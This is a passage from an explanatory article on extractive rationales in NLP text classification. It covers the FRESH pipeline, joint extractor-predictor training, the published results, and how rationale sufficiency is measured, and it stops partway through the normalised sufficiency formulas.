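# Extractive rationales from a FRESH-style pipeline: training a classifier on selected text and testing whether that text suffices

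## What an extractive rationale is, and why a second classifier was brought in

An extractive rationale is a part of a text that a computer system selects to explain its prediction about that text. Researchers in natural language processing use rationales mostly in text classification, which means giving a text a label, such as the topic of a news story or whether a film review is favourable. Neural networks do this well, but they output a label without a reason. FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding) is a method for supplying the reason. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* as a simpler replacement for an earlier family of systems, and most of its design is meant to solve problems those systems had.

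A classifier labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive. Someone justifying that label would probably point to "the acting is superb", and those four words are the rationale. The mask records the choice with one digit per word, 1 for kept and 0 for dropped, which here gives 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1. Strictly, the units are tokens, the pieces into which a program cuts text before a network processes it. A common word is usually one token and a rare word may be several, but for most purposes "word" is close enough.

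To choose words automatically, a system needs an attribution score for each word, a number that represents its importance. Attention weights are a popular source of these scores. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, each layer computes a new vector at every position as a weighted average of vectors from across the text, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. Another option is a gradient score, the size of the derivative of the model's output with respect to a word's input vector, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2$. It measures how far the output would move if that vector changed very slightly.

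The classifiers in FRESH are versions of BERT, the transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT's base version has twelve layers, and in each, a word's vector can draw on the words on both sides of it. For classification, the program puts a special marker token in front of the text and passes only that marker's final vector to the output layer. After twelve rounds of averaging, that vector can contain information from anywhere in the review.

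### Why a heatmap is a doubtful explanation

A large attention weight at a word's position does not show that the word itself mattered to the prediction, although most people will read the dark words in an attention heatmap that way. By the upper layers, the vector at "superb" also carries information from words such as "acting", "but" and "thin", and the weight does not show which of them mattered. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran 408 short texts through BERT and used gradients to estimate, approximately, how much of each vector came from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more at 30% of positions. A learned linear mapping could still recover 93% of the words from the last layer's vectors, but being able to identify a word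 from its vector does not show that the model used that word. A separate objection comes from Jain and Wallace (2019), who found in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different sets of attention weights could give equivalent predictions. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that their search had treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. That dispute does not resolve the problem of vectors mixing information from several words.

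### Faithfulness and plausibility

The complaint about heatmaps concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what a specified model used to reach its output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces people or matches what they would have marked themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to measure the two separately because many papers conflated them.

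An explanation can easily have one and lack the other. Suppose a classifier has picked up that reviews naming a certain studio are mostly positive, and it labels our review by the studio's name somewhere further down the page. A second program, trained on passages that people highlighted, marks "the acting is superb". Readers will find this convincing, and as an account of the classifier it is false. For the reverse case, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) gives an example of a rationale that consists of a single full stop. If a classifier received only the full stop, then the full stop is what it used, and the explanation is faithful to that classifier while persuading nobody. (A full stop can predict a label if the selecting network picks it mainly for reviews of one kind.)

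Jacovi and Goldberg worried more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagined a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though those words had no bearing on its predictions.

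### Selecting and predicting with two networks

One solution is to build a classifier whose only input is the rationale, instead of interpreting one that takes the whole text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) did this with two networks in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. The first is an extractor, which they call the generator. It takes the full text and outputs a probability of keeping each word, and the program samples a mask from those probabilities to select the words to keep. The second is the predictor, which they call the encoder. It takes the kept words and outputs the label.

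The point of the second classifier, the predictor, is that it receives only the words in the rationale. However complex it is and however freely it mixes its inputs, words outside the rationale contribute nothing to its calculation. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion." The excluded words may well have affected the extractor's choice, since the extractor had the whole text.

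Lei and colleagues gave the extractor no examples of good rationales. The training data were texts and their labels, and two requirements did the rest. A rationale had to be short, so that a person could take it in, and it had to be sufficient, meaning that the kept words alone should lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. For a text $x$ with true label $y$ and a mask $z$, the cost is

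$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = \lVert \text{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the predictor's squared error, the second counts the kept words, and the third counts the places where the mask switches between keeping and dropping words. The third term therefore penalizes scattered words more than a phrase. In their main test of rationale quality, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. The phrase "the acting is superb" then adds $4\lambda_1$ for its four words and $2\lambda_1$ for its one switch, a penalty of $6\lambda_1$. Keeping just "acting" and "superb" removes two words but makes three switches, which raises the penalty to $8\lambda_1$. The single word "superb" has a penalty of only $3\lambda_1$, so it gives the lowest total of the three unless the predictor does noticeably worse with it.

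Both networks train together to minimise the expected cost over the masks that the extractor might produce:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_g} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{gen}(x)}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta_g$ and $\theta_e$ are the parameters of the extractor and the predictor. The error term compares the predictor's output with the true label. Lei and colleagues describe sufficiency as agreement with the prediction from the full input, but the objective includes no full-text model. Training therefore rewards accurate predictions from few words, which differs slightly from sufficiency as they describe it.

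They tested the system on beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. Ratings for different aspects of the same beer tend to be correlated, so the researchers trained on subsets where the correlation was weaker. When the extractor kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words fell in sentences about appearance. Choosing a similar number of words by attention weight gave 80.6%. This is good evidence that the system finds the relevant part of a review, but agreement with human annotations measures plausibility, and the argument for faithfulness depends on the architecture instead.

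### Why training them together is hard

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps, based on how a slight change in each would affect the error. A mask entry can only be 0 or 1, so the error signal from the predictor cannot pass back through the draw to the extractor. Computing the expected cost exactly is also impractical, because a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible masks. Our nine-word review has 512, and a beer review of average length, about 145 words, has more than $10^{43}$.

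Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient by sampling, with a version of REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning. It rests on the identity

$$\nabla_{\theta_g} \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\, \nabla_{\theta_g} \log p(z|x)\right]$$

In practice the program draws a few masks, computes the loss for each, and shifts probability from masks with a high loss to those with a low one. The resulting estimate is right on average, but it varies widely when only a few masks are drawn. Each draw yields one number for the entire mask, so if a mask of twenty words did well, that number doesn't show which of them helped. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the system on top of BERT and trained it on a benchmark of sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed across five runs. For rationales that were a single span, its F1 score (a measure of classification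 quality that runs from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

Runs can also collapse. When Jain and colleagues searched for good values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, many runs ended with the extractor keeping the entire document or no words at all. The cost function encourages both outcomes. A mask of all ones gives the predictor the full text, as in an ordinary classifier, while a mask of all zeros incurs no length penalty. Neither mask switches between ones and zeros, so the penalty for broken spans is zero for both, and raising it pushes the extractor towards them. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) saw this happen when they raised that penalty in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. They attribute such failures to the weak signal from REINFORCE, which a strong penalty easily overwhelms.

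Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, removed the need for REINFORCE. They draw each mask entry from a distribution they devised, called HardKuma. To build it, they take a smooth distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, stretch it slightly past both ends, then clip values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many draws are therefore exactly 0 or 1. Each draw is computed by a formula from a random number and parameters from the extractor, so gradients can flow through it. The expected number of kept words can also be computed exactly, so a researcher can set a target such as 10% of the text and let training adjust the penalty to match. On the beer reviews, this method raised precision for palate to 89.8%, against 80.5% for their reimplementation of the 2016 system at the same length. On film-review sentences with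 five possible labels, it reached 45.8% accuracy using about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the older method and 47.4% for a full-text model.

The differentiable version is better, at least on the recurrent networks it was designed for. Jain and colleagues report that on BERT it, too, tended to keep all of the text or none of it. Their test put the method at a disadvantage because they reused the original settings and updated only BERT's top two layers, and they suspected that zeroing out word vectors works badly in that setup.

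Smoother gradients do not cure a further problem, which *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* analyses. The predictor trains only on what the extractor selects. Imagine a two-sentence review whose first sentence is the better evidence, and an unlucky start in which the extractor keeps choosing the second. The predictor becomes good with second sentences and stays bad with first ones, so switching to the first sentence now makes the error worse, and the extractor has no reason to switch. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* illustrates this with made-up losses:

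| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

From the bottom right corner, if either network changes alone, the loss rises from 2 to 10 or 20, so the pair never gets to 1. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the extractor's selection probabilities. If the predictor always adapts as well as it can, the loss becomes the minimum of many such linear functions, which is concave. Its minima lie at the corners, where the extractor always picks the same sentence, and a corner can be a local minimum without being the best one.

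Jain and colleagues responded by training the parts separately. In FRESH, a classifier trained on full texts supplies attribution scores, and a simple rule turns the scores into rationales of a fixed length. The predictor then trains on those rationales like any other labelled dataset, with no masks to sample. The selection cannot collapse because its length is set in advance, and since it does not depend on the predictor, the two cannot reinforce each other's poor choices. The predictor still receives only the rationale, so the guarantee about excluded words still holds. However, the extractor gets no signal about whether the predictor can use the words it kept. Joint training at least pushed towards sufficient selections, but with separate training one has to test afterwards whether the selected words suffice.

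## How the FRESH pipeline works and how well it predicts

FRESH has three components, and a researcher trains them one after another. The support model is the full-text classifier that scores the words. The extractor, which is either a fixed rule or a trained model, turns the scores into a rationale, and the predictor labels the text from that rationale alone. Jain and colleagues presented the method in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In outline:

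```
support = train a classifier on (full text, label) pairs

for every text x in the training, validation and test sets:
    s = score each word of x, using support
    k = chosen fraction × number of words in x
    z = mask keeping the k highest-scoring words         (top-k)
        or the k-word span with the highest total score  (contiguous)
    r = the words of x that z keeps

optional: train a tagger to predict z from x,
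          then let the tagger choose r for every text

predictor = train a new classifier on (r, label) pairs
result    = macro F1 of predictor on the test rationales
```

A new review therefore goes through two classifiers. The support model takes the whole review and could label it, but FRESH gives the user the predictor's label instead.

### Scoring the words

Jain and colleagues tried two kinds of attribution score. The first uses attention. Each layer of BERT computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, known as heads, and the base version has twelve. The relevant weights are those that update the marker token, since the label depends on its final vector. Jain and colleagues took these weights from the second-to-last layer and averaged them over the heads. Where the program had split a word into pieces, they added up the weights of the pieces. The score of a word $w$ is then

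$$s_w = \sum_{j \in w} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(h)}_{m,j}$$

where $m$ is the position of the marker, $j$ runs over the pieces of the word, $H$ is the number of heads, and $\alpha^{(h)}_{m,j}$ is the weight on piece $j$ in head $h$. If "throughout" splits into "through" and "out", with average weights of .05 and .03, its score is .08. Weights on the marker tokens themselves do not count.

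The second kind is the gradient score from the previous section, though any other method that gives each word a number would also work. The scores need not faithfully explain the support model, because FRESH uses the rationale to explain only the predictor.

### Cutting the scores into a rationale

Take the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout", and suppose that the support model yields these invented scores:

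| The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb | throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .02 | .08 | .03 | .20 | .10 | .02 | .12 | .05 | .30 | .08 |

With three words to keep, the top-k rule selects the three highest-scoring words wherever they fall. In their original order, those words are "thin acting superb". The contiguous rule adds up the scores in each of the eight possible three-word spans and selects the span with the highest total. That span is "acting is superb" at .47, followed by "is superb throughout" at .43. The best span that includes the criticism, "is thin but", totals .33.

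Both selections use the same scores, but a reader learns different things from them. "Acting is superb" is easy to follow, but it omits the word with the second-highest score and any hint that the reviewer had a complaint. "Thin acting superb" keeps the complaint but attaches it to the wrong noun, so the acting seems thin. The predictor has to work from the same garbled phrase.

Changing the length can matter just as much. With two words, the rules give "thin superb" and "superb throughout". With four, top-k gives "thin but acting superb", which restores the contrast. With five, "plot" and "throughout" tie for the last place at .08. Picking "plot" gives "plot thin but acting superb", which keeps nearly all of the sentence's meaning, while picking "throughout" omits the plot.

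*Learning to Explain* (2026) breaks such ties in favour of the earlier word. It uses the top-k rule to compare attribution methods with human highlights, and sets $k$ to the average number of words that annotators marked in the training texts. This $k$ is 3 for sentences from film reviews and 9 for a hate-speech dataset, regardless of text length.

Jain and colleagues made $k$ a fraction of each text's length instead. For datasets with human rationales, they used the average share of words that annotators had marked, rounded to the nearest ten percent. For the others, they used 20%. For Movies, a dataset of long film reviews, this gave 30%, which looks generous. Annotators marked an average of 31% of the words in the test reviews but only 9% in the training reviews.

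### The 2020 experiments

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five English datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Average words per text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 17 | 20% (about 3 words) |
| AGNews | Which of four topics does a news item belong to? | 30 | 20% (6 words) |
| Evidence Inference | How did a treatment in a clinical trial affect an outcome, compared with an alternative? | 349 | 10% (about 35 words) |
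| Movies | Is a film review positive or negative? | 728 | 30% (about 218 words) |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true? | 297 | 20% (about 59 words) |

In Evidence Inference and MultiRC, each text comes with a query. The rationale consists only of words from the text, but the models also take the full query. Jain and colleagues used BERT for SST and AGNews, a variant called RoBERTa for MultiRC, and SciBERT, a version trained on scientific text, for Evidence Inference. They trained only the top two layers of each model.

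The performance measure is macro F1. For a given label, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of texts with that label that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 averages it over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The table gives the score of a full-text model and the best average for each rationale method, over runs with different random seeds (five for FRESH).

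| Dataset | Full text | Best FRESH variant | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | .90 | .81 (attention, either rule) | .74 | .60 |
| AGNews | .94 | .91 (attention, top-k) | .92 | .77 |
| Evidence Inference | .73 | .68 (attention, contiguous) | .53 | .50 |
| Movies | .95 | .94 (attention, top-k, or gradient, contiguous) | .87 | not reported |
| MultiRC | .68 | .67 (gradient, contiguous) | .64 | .44 |

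FRESH comes within .05 of the full-text model on every dataset except SST, where the classifier sees only three words of a seventeen-word sentence. However, these scores are for the best of four variants on each dataset, chosen by test score. Choosing attention with the top-k rule in advance would have given .81, .91, .66, .94 and .63. Gradient scores would have done worse on SST, at .70.

The close result on MultiRC is less impressive because the predictor was compared with a weak full-text model. That model scored only .68 on a task with two answers, where random guessing would score about .50. The predictor also had the full question and proposed answer, and the results do not show how well it would have done without any of the passage.

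More importantly, the comparison has no row for randomly selected words, so we can't tell how much of FRESH's performance is due to the scoring. A random 218 words from a long film review would probably include several opinions, and a predictor trained on such samples might do well too. Jain and colleagues included random selections in a separate study with human readers, but they didn't train a predictor on them.

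### How fair the comparison with joint training was

FRESH beat the jointly trained system of Lei and colleagues on four datasets and did slightly worse on AGNews. It also needed less tuning. For the joint system, Jain and colleagues tried twenty settings of the two penalty weights on each dataset and kept the best. They had to repeat the search when they changed the target length. FRESH has no such weights and needs two training runs, or three with a tagger.

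Jain and colleagues also gave the joint system a gentler length penalty than the original, $\lambda_1 \max(0, |z|/L - d)$, where $L$ is the length of the text and $d$ the target share. The penalty is zero until the rationale exceeds the target. Runs still collapsed, so they cut the rationales of both joint systems to the fixed length at test time before passing them to the predictor.

The cut makes the lengths comparable, but it puts the joint systems at a disadvantage. If an extractor kept the entire text throughout training, its predictor was trained only on full texts but receives a fifth of a text at test time. The FRESH predictor was trained on rationales of the test length, so part of the gap may come from this mismatch.

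FRESH was usually more stable across seeds. On SST, where the joint system of Lei and colleagues varied widely, FRESH's runs with attention scores ranged only from .80 to .82. On Evidence Inference, however, FRESH's best variant ranged from .59 to .73, a spread of .14, compared with the joint system's .11 with contiguous spans and .15 with the top-k cut.

The figures for Bastings and colleagues' method need particular caution. For AGNews, Jain and colleagues report an average of .77 and a range from .18 to .78. Five runs with one at .18 and none above .78 can average at most .66, so either the average or the range must not be what its label suggests. The low end still indicates that one run failed almost completely.

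### A trained extractor, human labels and a shared word budget

The optional tagger is a BERT model that decides separately for each word whether to keep it. It learns from the masks that the cutting rule produced. On its own, it did not improve results in the 2020 experiments, which is unsurprising because those masks contain only the rule's own choices.

Unlike a fixed rule, the tagger can also learn from human rationales. Jain and colleagues tested this on Evidence Inference and MultiRC, providing human rationales for 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training texts. These raised the predictor's score slightly on Evidence Inference and made no difference on MultiRC. The joint system of Lei and colleagues gained considerably more on Evidence Inference, though it had more room to improve because it started from a much lower score. Its results still varied a lot between seeds.

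The pipeline can also keep 20% of all the words in a dataset, rather than 20% of each text, so that some texts keep a larger share than others. The dataset-wide top-k rule first guarantees each text a few words so that none ends up empty, then ranks all the words in the dataset together. The contiguous version starts with a short span in each text. It then adds one word at a time, always to the text whose best span would gain the most score, until it reaches the 20% limit.

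Jain and colleagues report that a t-test found no significant difference between dataset-wide and per-text budgets. Their figures support this for the top-k rule but not for contiguous spans. With contiguous spans, the dataset-wide budget gave a lower average F1 in all ten comparisons (five datasets, two kinds of score), and five of the differences had p-values below .05. The largest losses were on AGNews, at .043 with gradient scores and .026 with attention scores, both with p-values that round to zero. On Movies, the losses were .022 and .023, with p-values of .003 and .035. The remaining significant loss was .013, on SST with attention scores.

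These losses are small, but on Movies they are larger than the .01 gap between the best FRESH variant and the full-text model. A dataset-wide budget also requires all the test texts in advance, so it does not suit a system that classifies texts as they arrive. It also compares scores across texts that may not share a scale. The attention weights within one text sum to at most 1, so words in a long text tend to have lower scores than words in a short one.

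### Later reruns and the choice of scoring method

The full-text models of 2020 were rather weak on two of the datasets, and later reruns with stronger models gave better results for FRESH. *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) used attention scores with the top-k rule. The predictor reached .83 on SST against .91 for the full-text model, .92 against .93 on AGNews, .82 against .82 on Evidence Inference, and .75 against .76 on MultiRC. Contiguous spans did worse on all four, most clearly on MultiRC, where they reached .70. On a fifth dataset, of tweets with three sentiment labels, top-k rationales reached .48 against .58 for the full-text model.

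The two large losses are on sentiment in very short texts, where keeping 20% leaves only three or four words. AGNews items are fairly short too, so length can't fully explain the losses. Perhaps a single name is often enough to identify a story as sport, while sentiment can depend on how several words combine.

*Enjoy the Salience* also proposes a change to the support model. Before training, an algorithm called TextRank scores each word by how central it is in a network of nearby words, without using the labels. A second term in the training loss then penalizes the support model when its attention weights depart from those scores:

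$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha, \sigma)$$

$\mathcal{L}_c$ is the usual classification loss, $\alpha$ the attention weights, and $\sigma$ the TextRank scores. KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. With rationales from this support model, the predictor's score rose from .83 to .87 on SST and from .48 to .53 on the tweets. On the other three datasets, its score changed by at most .01. The support model was no more accurate on full texts than before, so the gains came from changes in which words it scored highly.

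The choice of attribution method can matter far more than this. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) ran FRESH with plain attention and four other methods. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and input-times-gradient multiplies a word's vector by its gradient. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input. The table gives macro F1 with the top-k rule.

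| Dataset (share kept) | Full text | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Attention | Input-times-gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | .901 | .877 | .844 | .811 | .763 | .768 |
| IMDB film reviews (2%) | .911 | .879 | .872 | .804 | .598 | .597 |
| Yelp reviews (10%) | .969 | .940 | .936 | .904 | .705 | .719 |
| Amazon musical instruments (20%) | .715 | .698 | .697 | .621 | .456 | .486 |

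On IMDB, the same share of the text gives a nearly adequate classifier with one attribution method and a poor one with another. A low score for a FRESH predictor therefore does not establish that so few words are too few to predict the label, since the attribution method may have picked the wrong ones. The pipeline can also perform better than it did with the attention and gradient scores from 2020.

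The best cutting rule also depends on the scores. Contiguous spans lowered the result for scaled attention on IMDB from .879 to .832, but raised the result for input-times-gradient on Yelp from .705 to .818. Perhaps spans help when scores are noisy because they include useful words next to a badly chosen one. Chrysostomou and Aletras report an even larger gain for integrated gradients on IMDB, from .597 to .825, but the .825 looks like a copying error. Every result they list for integrated gradients with contiguous spans is identical, down to the standard deviation, to the result for some other attribution method on the same data.

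They also trained the method of Bastings and colleagues, this time on the kind of recurrent network it was designed for. It scored within .041 of its own full-text model on SST, .054 on IMDB and .036 on Yelp, and within .013 on three sets of Amazon reviews. The corresponding losses for FRESH with scaled attention were .024, .032 and .029, and between .017 and .045 on the Amazon reviews. The two approaches therefore had similar losses, although on SST the joint method kept 57% of the words and FRESH kept 20%. The similar losses suggest that the joint method's very low scores in the 2020 comparison came mostly from the unfavourable setup there, not from joint training itself.

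FRESH can also fail badly on unfamiliar texts. With scaled attention, a system trained on SST and tested on Yelp matched the full-text model, at .881 against .879. But when trained on Yelp and tested on SST, it scored only .593, while the full-text model scored .868. In such a test, the text is unfamiliar to both the support model and the predictor, and if the support model scores the words badly, the predictor still sees only the few that were selected.

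Two other papers show the range of results. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), a FRESH predictor using DeepLift scores reached .971 on Yelp, about the same as the .969 for the full text. In *UNIREX* (2021), FRESH reached only .729 on e-SNLI, where full-text models scored about .908. The e-SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This requires comparing the two sentences in detail, so removing words probably does more harm than in a restaurant review. FRESH's e-SNLI score had a standard deviation of .087, which shows that separate training does not guarantee stable results.

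### Choosing the length and the method for each text

A fixed share suits some texts better than others. A review that says "superb" may need a rationale of only one word, while one with mixed opinions may need ten. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Variable Instance-Level Explainability for Text Classification*, proposed choosing the rationale's length and the attribution method separately for each text. They developed the idea further in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2022).

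Their procedure deletes each candidate rationale from the text, runs the full-text model on what remains, and measures how far its output has moved. It then picks the candidate whose deletion has the largest effect:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z\ \Delta\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\setminus z})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the full-text model, $x_{\setminus z}$ is the text with the words selected by $z$ removed, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between two probability distributions over the labels. The candidates cover every attribution method in use, every length up to a maximum, and both cutting rules. For long texts, searching in steps of 2% of the text instead of one word at a time made the search about seven times faster.

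Suppose the full-text model gives "positive" a probability of .90 for the example sentence. Deleting "superb" might lower it to .35. Deleting "thin" as well removes a criticism, so the probability might rise to .50, and also deleting "acting" might bring it to .48. If the procedure scores rationales by the change in this probability, it would choose "superb" alone, even with room for three words. A longer rationale can reduce the change by including evidence for the other label.

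In the 2022 experiments, average rationale length fell from 20% to 16% of the text on SST and AGNews, from 20% to 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. In most cases the shorter rationales scored higher on comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the full-text model's confidence when the rationale is deleted. Choosing every setting separately for each text gave the highest comprehensiveness on all four datasets. On MultiRC it reached .69, compared with .47 for the best fixed settings. Part of this improvement is expected, because the procedure selects rationales by nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures.

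A different test, same-model sufficiency, measures how well the full-text model keeps its confidence when it receives only the rationale. Choosing settings separately for each text usually gave worse results on this test. On Evidence Inference, choosing every setting per text scored .49, while the best fixed settings scored .85 (higher is better). A word whose removal changes the prediction may not be enough to support that prediction on its own.

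Chrysostomou and Aletras wanted to explain the full-text model, so they did not train a predictor on these rationales. Their procedure could replace the cutting step in FRESH without any other change, but their experiments do not show whether it would improve the predictor. The poorer sufficiency scores give some reason to doubt that it would, though a predictor trained on short rationales can adapt to them, unlike a fixed full-text model.

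### Similar systems with other aims

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), from the same year as FRESH, describes a related setup. A classifier makes a decision, an explainer selects words as a message, and a "layperson" must infer the decision from the message alone. The score is the share of texts for which the layperson reproduces the classifier's decision. FRESH instead trains its predictor on the true labels, so the predictor can disagree with the support model without penalty, and training does not measure how often it does.

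Separate training has not replaced joint training in research. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still treats Lei and colleagues' jointly trained extractor and predictor as the standard framework, with a smoother sampling method in place of REINFORCE.

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stays close to the FRESH steps. It aims to identify suspected overdoses before the official cause of death is available, which can take months. The system used 9,263 reports by investigators and a list of features that experts consider relevant, such as injection equipment at the scene. The labels for training the extractor came from a majority vote of three large language models on whether each sentence was evidence for each feature, rather than from attribution scores. A smaller model then learned to tag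 such sentences, and a separate classifier was trained on the tagged sentences alone.

With Llama-3.1 as the classifier, macro F1 was .778 on the extracted sentences and .811 on the full report. With Qwen3, it was .765 on the extracted sentences and .766 on the full report. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the rationale alone is not sufficient, which fits the Llama-3.1 result much better than the Qwen3 result.

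They got their best results, .829 and .831, by giving the classifier both the report and the extracted sentences. The extracted sentences helped even though they added no new text, perhaps by directing the classifier to the relevant passages. But a classifier with the whole report can also use sentences the tagger left out, so this version drops FRESH's defining restriction.

The tagger has a clearer role here than in the 2020 experiments because experts can correct it. With their feedback, its F1 for finding relevant sentences rose from .602 to .684. Its mistakes can lead to misclassification. In one overdose case, it extracted statements that investigators had found no illicit drugs and that the family knew of no drug use, and the classifier then labeled the death as not an overdose.

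## How the sufficiency of a rationale is measured

Researchers have tested sufficiency in different ways, and a rationale can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The overdose researchers trained a new classifier on the extracted sentences. In their out-of-domain study, Chrysostomou and Aletras measured how much confidence the full-text model kept when given only the rationale, without training a new classifier. Jain and colleagues use "sufficiency" to mean whether a person who sees only the rationale can give the right label.

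| Test | Who or what labels the rationale | The rationale passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained sufficiency | A new classifier trained on rationales | The new classifier is about as accurate as one trained on full texts |
| Same-model sufficiency | The original full-text model, unchanged | The model stays about as confident as it was on the full text |
| Sufficiency for people | A human reader | The reader gives the right label |

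The FRESH scores in the previous section, such as .94 on Movies against .95 for the full text, measure retrained sufficiency. Each score describes a classifier's accuracy over a whole dataset, while same-model sufficiency gives every text its own score. The tests also use different labels. Retraining and human reading use the true label, but same-model sufficiency normally uses the label that the full-text model predicted, so a rationale can score as fully sufficient even when that label is wrong.

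### The ERASER formulas

The standard formulas for a fixed model come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked rationales. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to label $j$ on text $x$, where $j$ is the label it predicts for the full text. Let $r$ be the rationale, and $x \setminus r$ the text with the rationale deleted. Then

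$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores both measure drops in the model's confidence. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because confidence falls little when the other words are removed, and a high comprehensiveness score, because confidence falls a lot when the rationale is removed. The sufficiency convention is awkward, since a high score means that the rationale is insufficient, and some later papers reverse the sign. Either score can be negative. A negative sufficiency score means that the model became more confident without the rest of the text.

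Because the length of a rationale is a choice, DeYoung and colleagues also average over several lengths, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For comprehensiveness, the average is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \left( m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \right)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of lengths and $r_k$ holds the highest-scoring words up to the $k$-th length. The version for sufficiency keeps those words instead of deleting them.

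These averages are hard to interpret without a comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored words picked at random. On Movies, the model's confidence fell by .097 on average when it was given only the words with the highest attention weights, and by .330 when it was given random words. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, the drop was .122 for both, so attention's seemingly good score was no better than chance. On e-SNLI, attention did worse than chance, with a drop of .583 against .487.

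DeYoung and colleagues computed these scores only for models that use the whole text. The formulas don't fit a FRESH predictor well, because they require its output on the full text, and the predictor never trained on full texts.

### Correcting for what the model does with no text

A classifier outputs probabilities even for an empty input, and those depend mostly on the balance of labels in its training data. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) shows how this distorts the scores. In one dataset, annotators highlighted personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. A comment without an attack has nothing to highlight, so its rationale is usually empty or nearly so. The model had learned to predict "no attack" for an empty input, which made an empty rationale look almost perfectly sufficient. In one example, the rationale scored .971 out of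 1 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness.

Carton and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and count any gain in confidence as no change. With $z$ for the mask and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label,

$$\text{Suff}(x,\hat{y},z) = 1 - \max\big(0,\ p(\hat{y}|x) - p(\hat{y}|x,z)\big)$$

$$\text{Comp}(x,\hat{y},z) = \max\big(0,\ p(\hat{y}|x) - p(\hat{y}|x,1-z)\big)$$

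They then rescale both scores by what happens when the model gets no text at all, written as a mask of all zeros:

$$\text{NormSuff}(x,\hat{y},z) = \frac{\text{Suff}(x,\hat{y},z) - \text{Suff}(x,\hat{y},0)}{1 - \text{Suff}(x,\hat{y},0)}$$

$$\text{NormComp}(x,\hat{y},z) = \frac{\text{Comp}(x,\hat{y},z)}{\text{Comp}(x,\hat{y},1)}$$

Both denominators equal the drop from the full text to the empty input, which Carton and colleagues call the null difference. They clip the results to lie between 0 and 1. As long as no drop is negative, normalised sufficiency simplifies to

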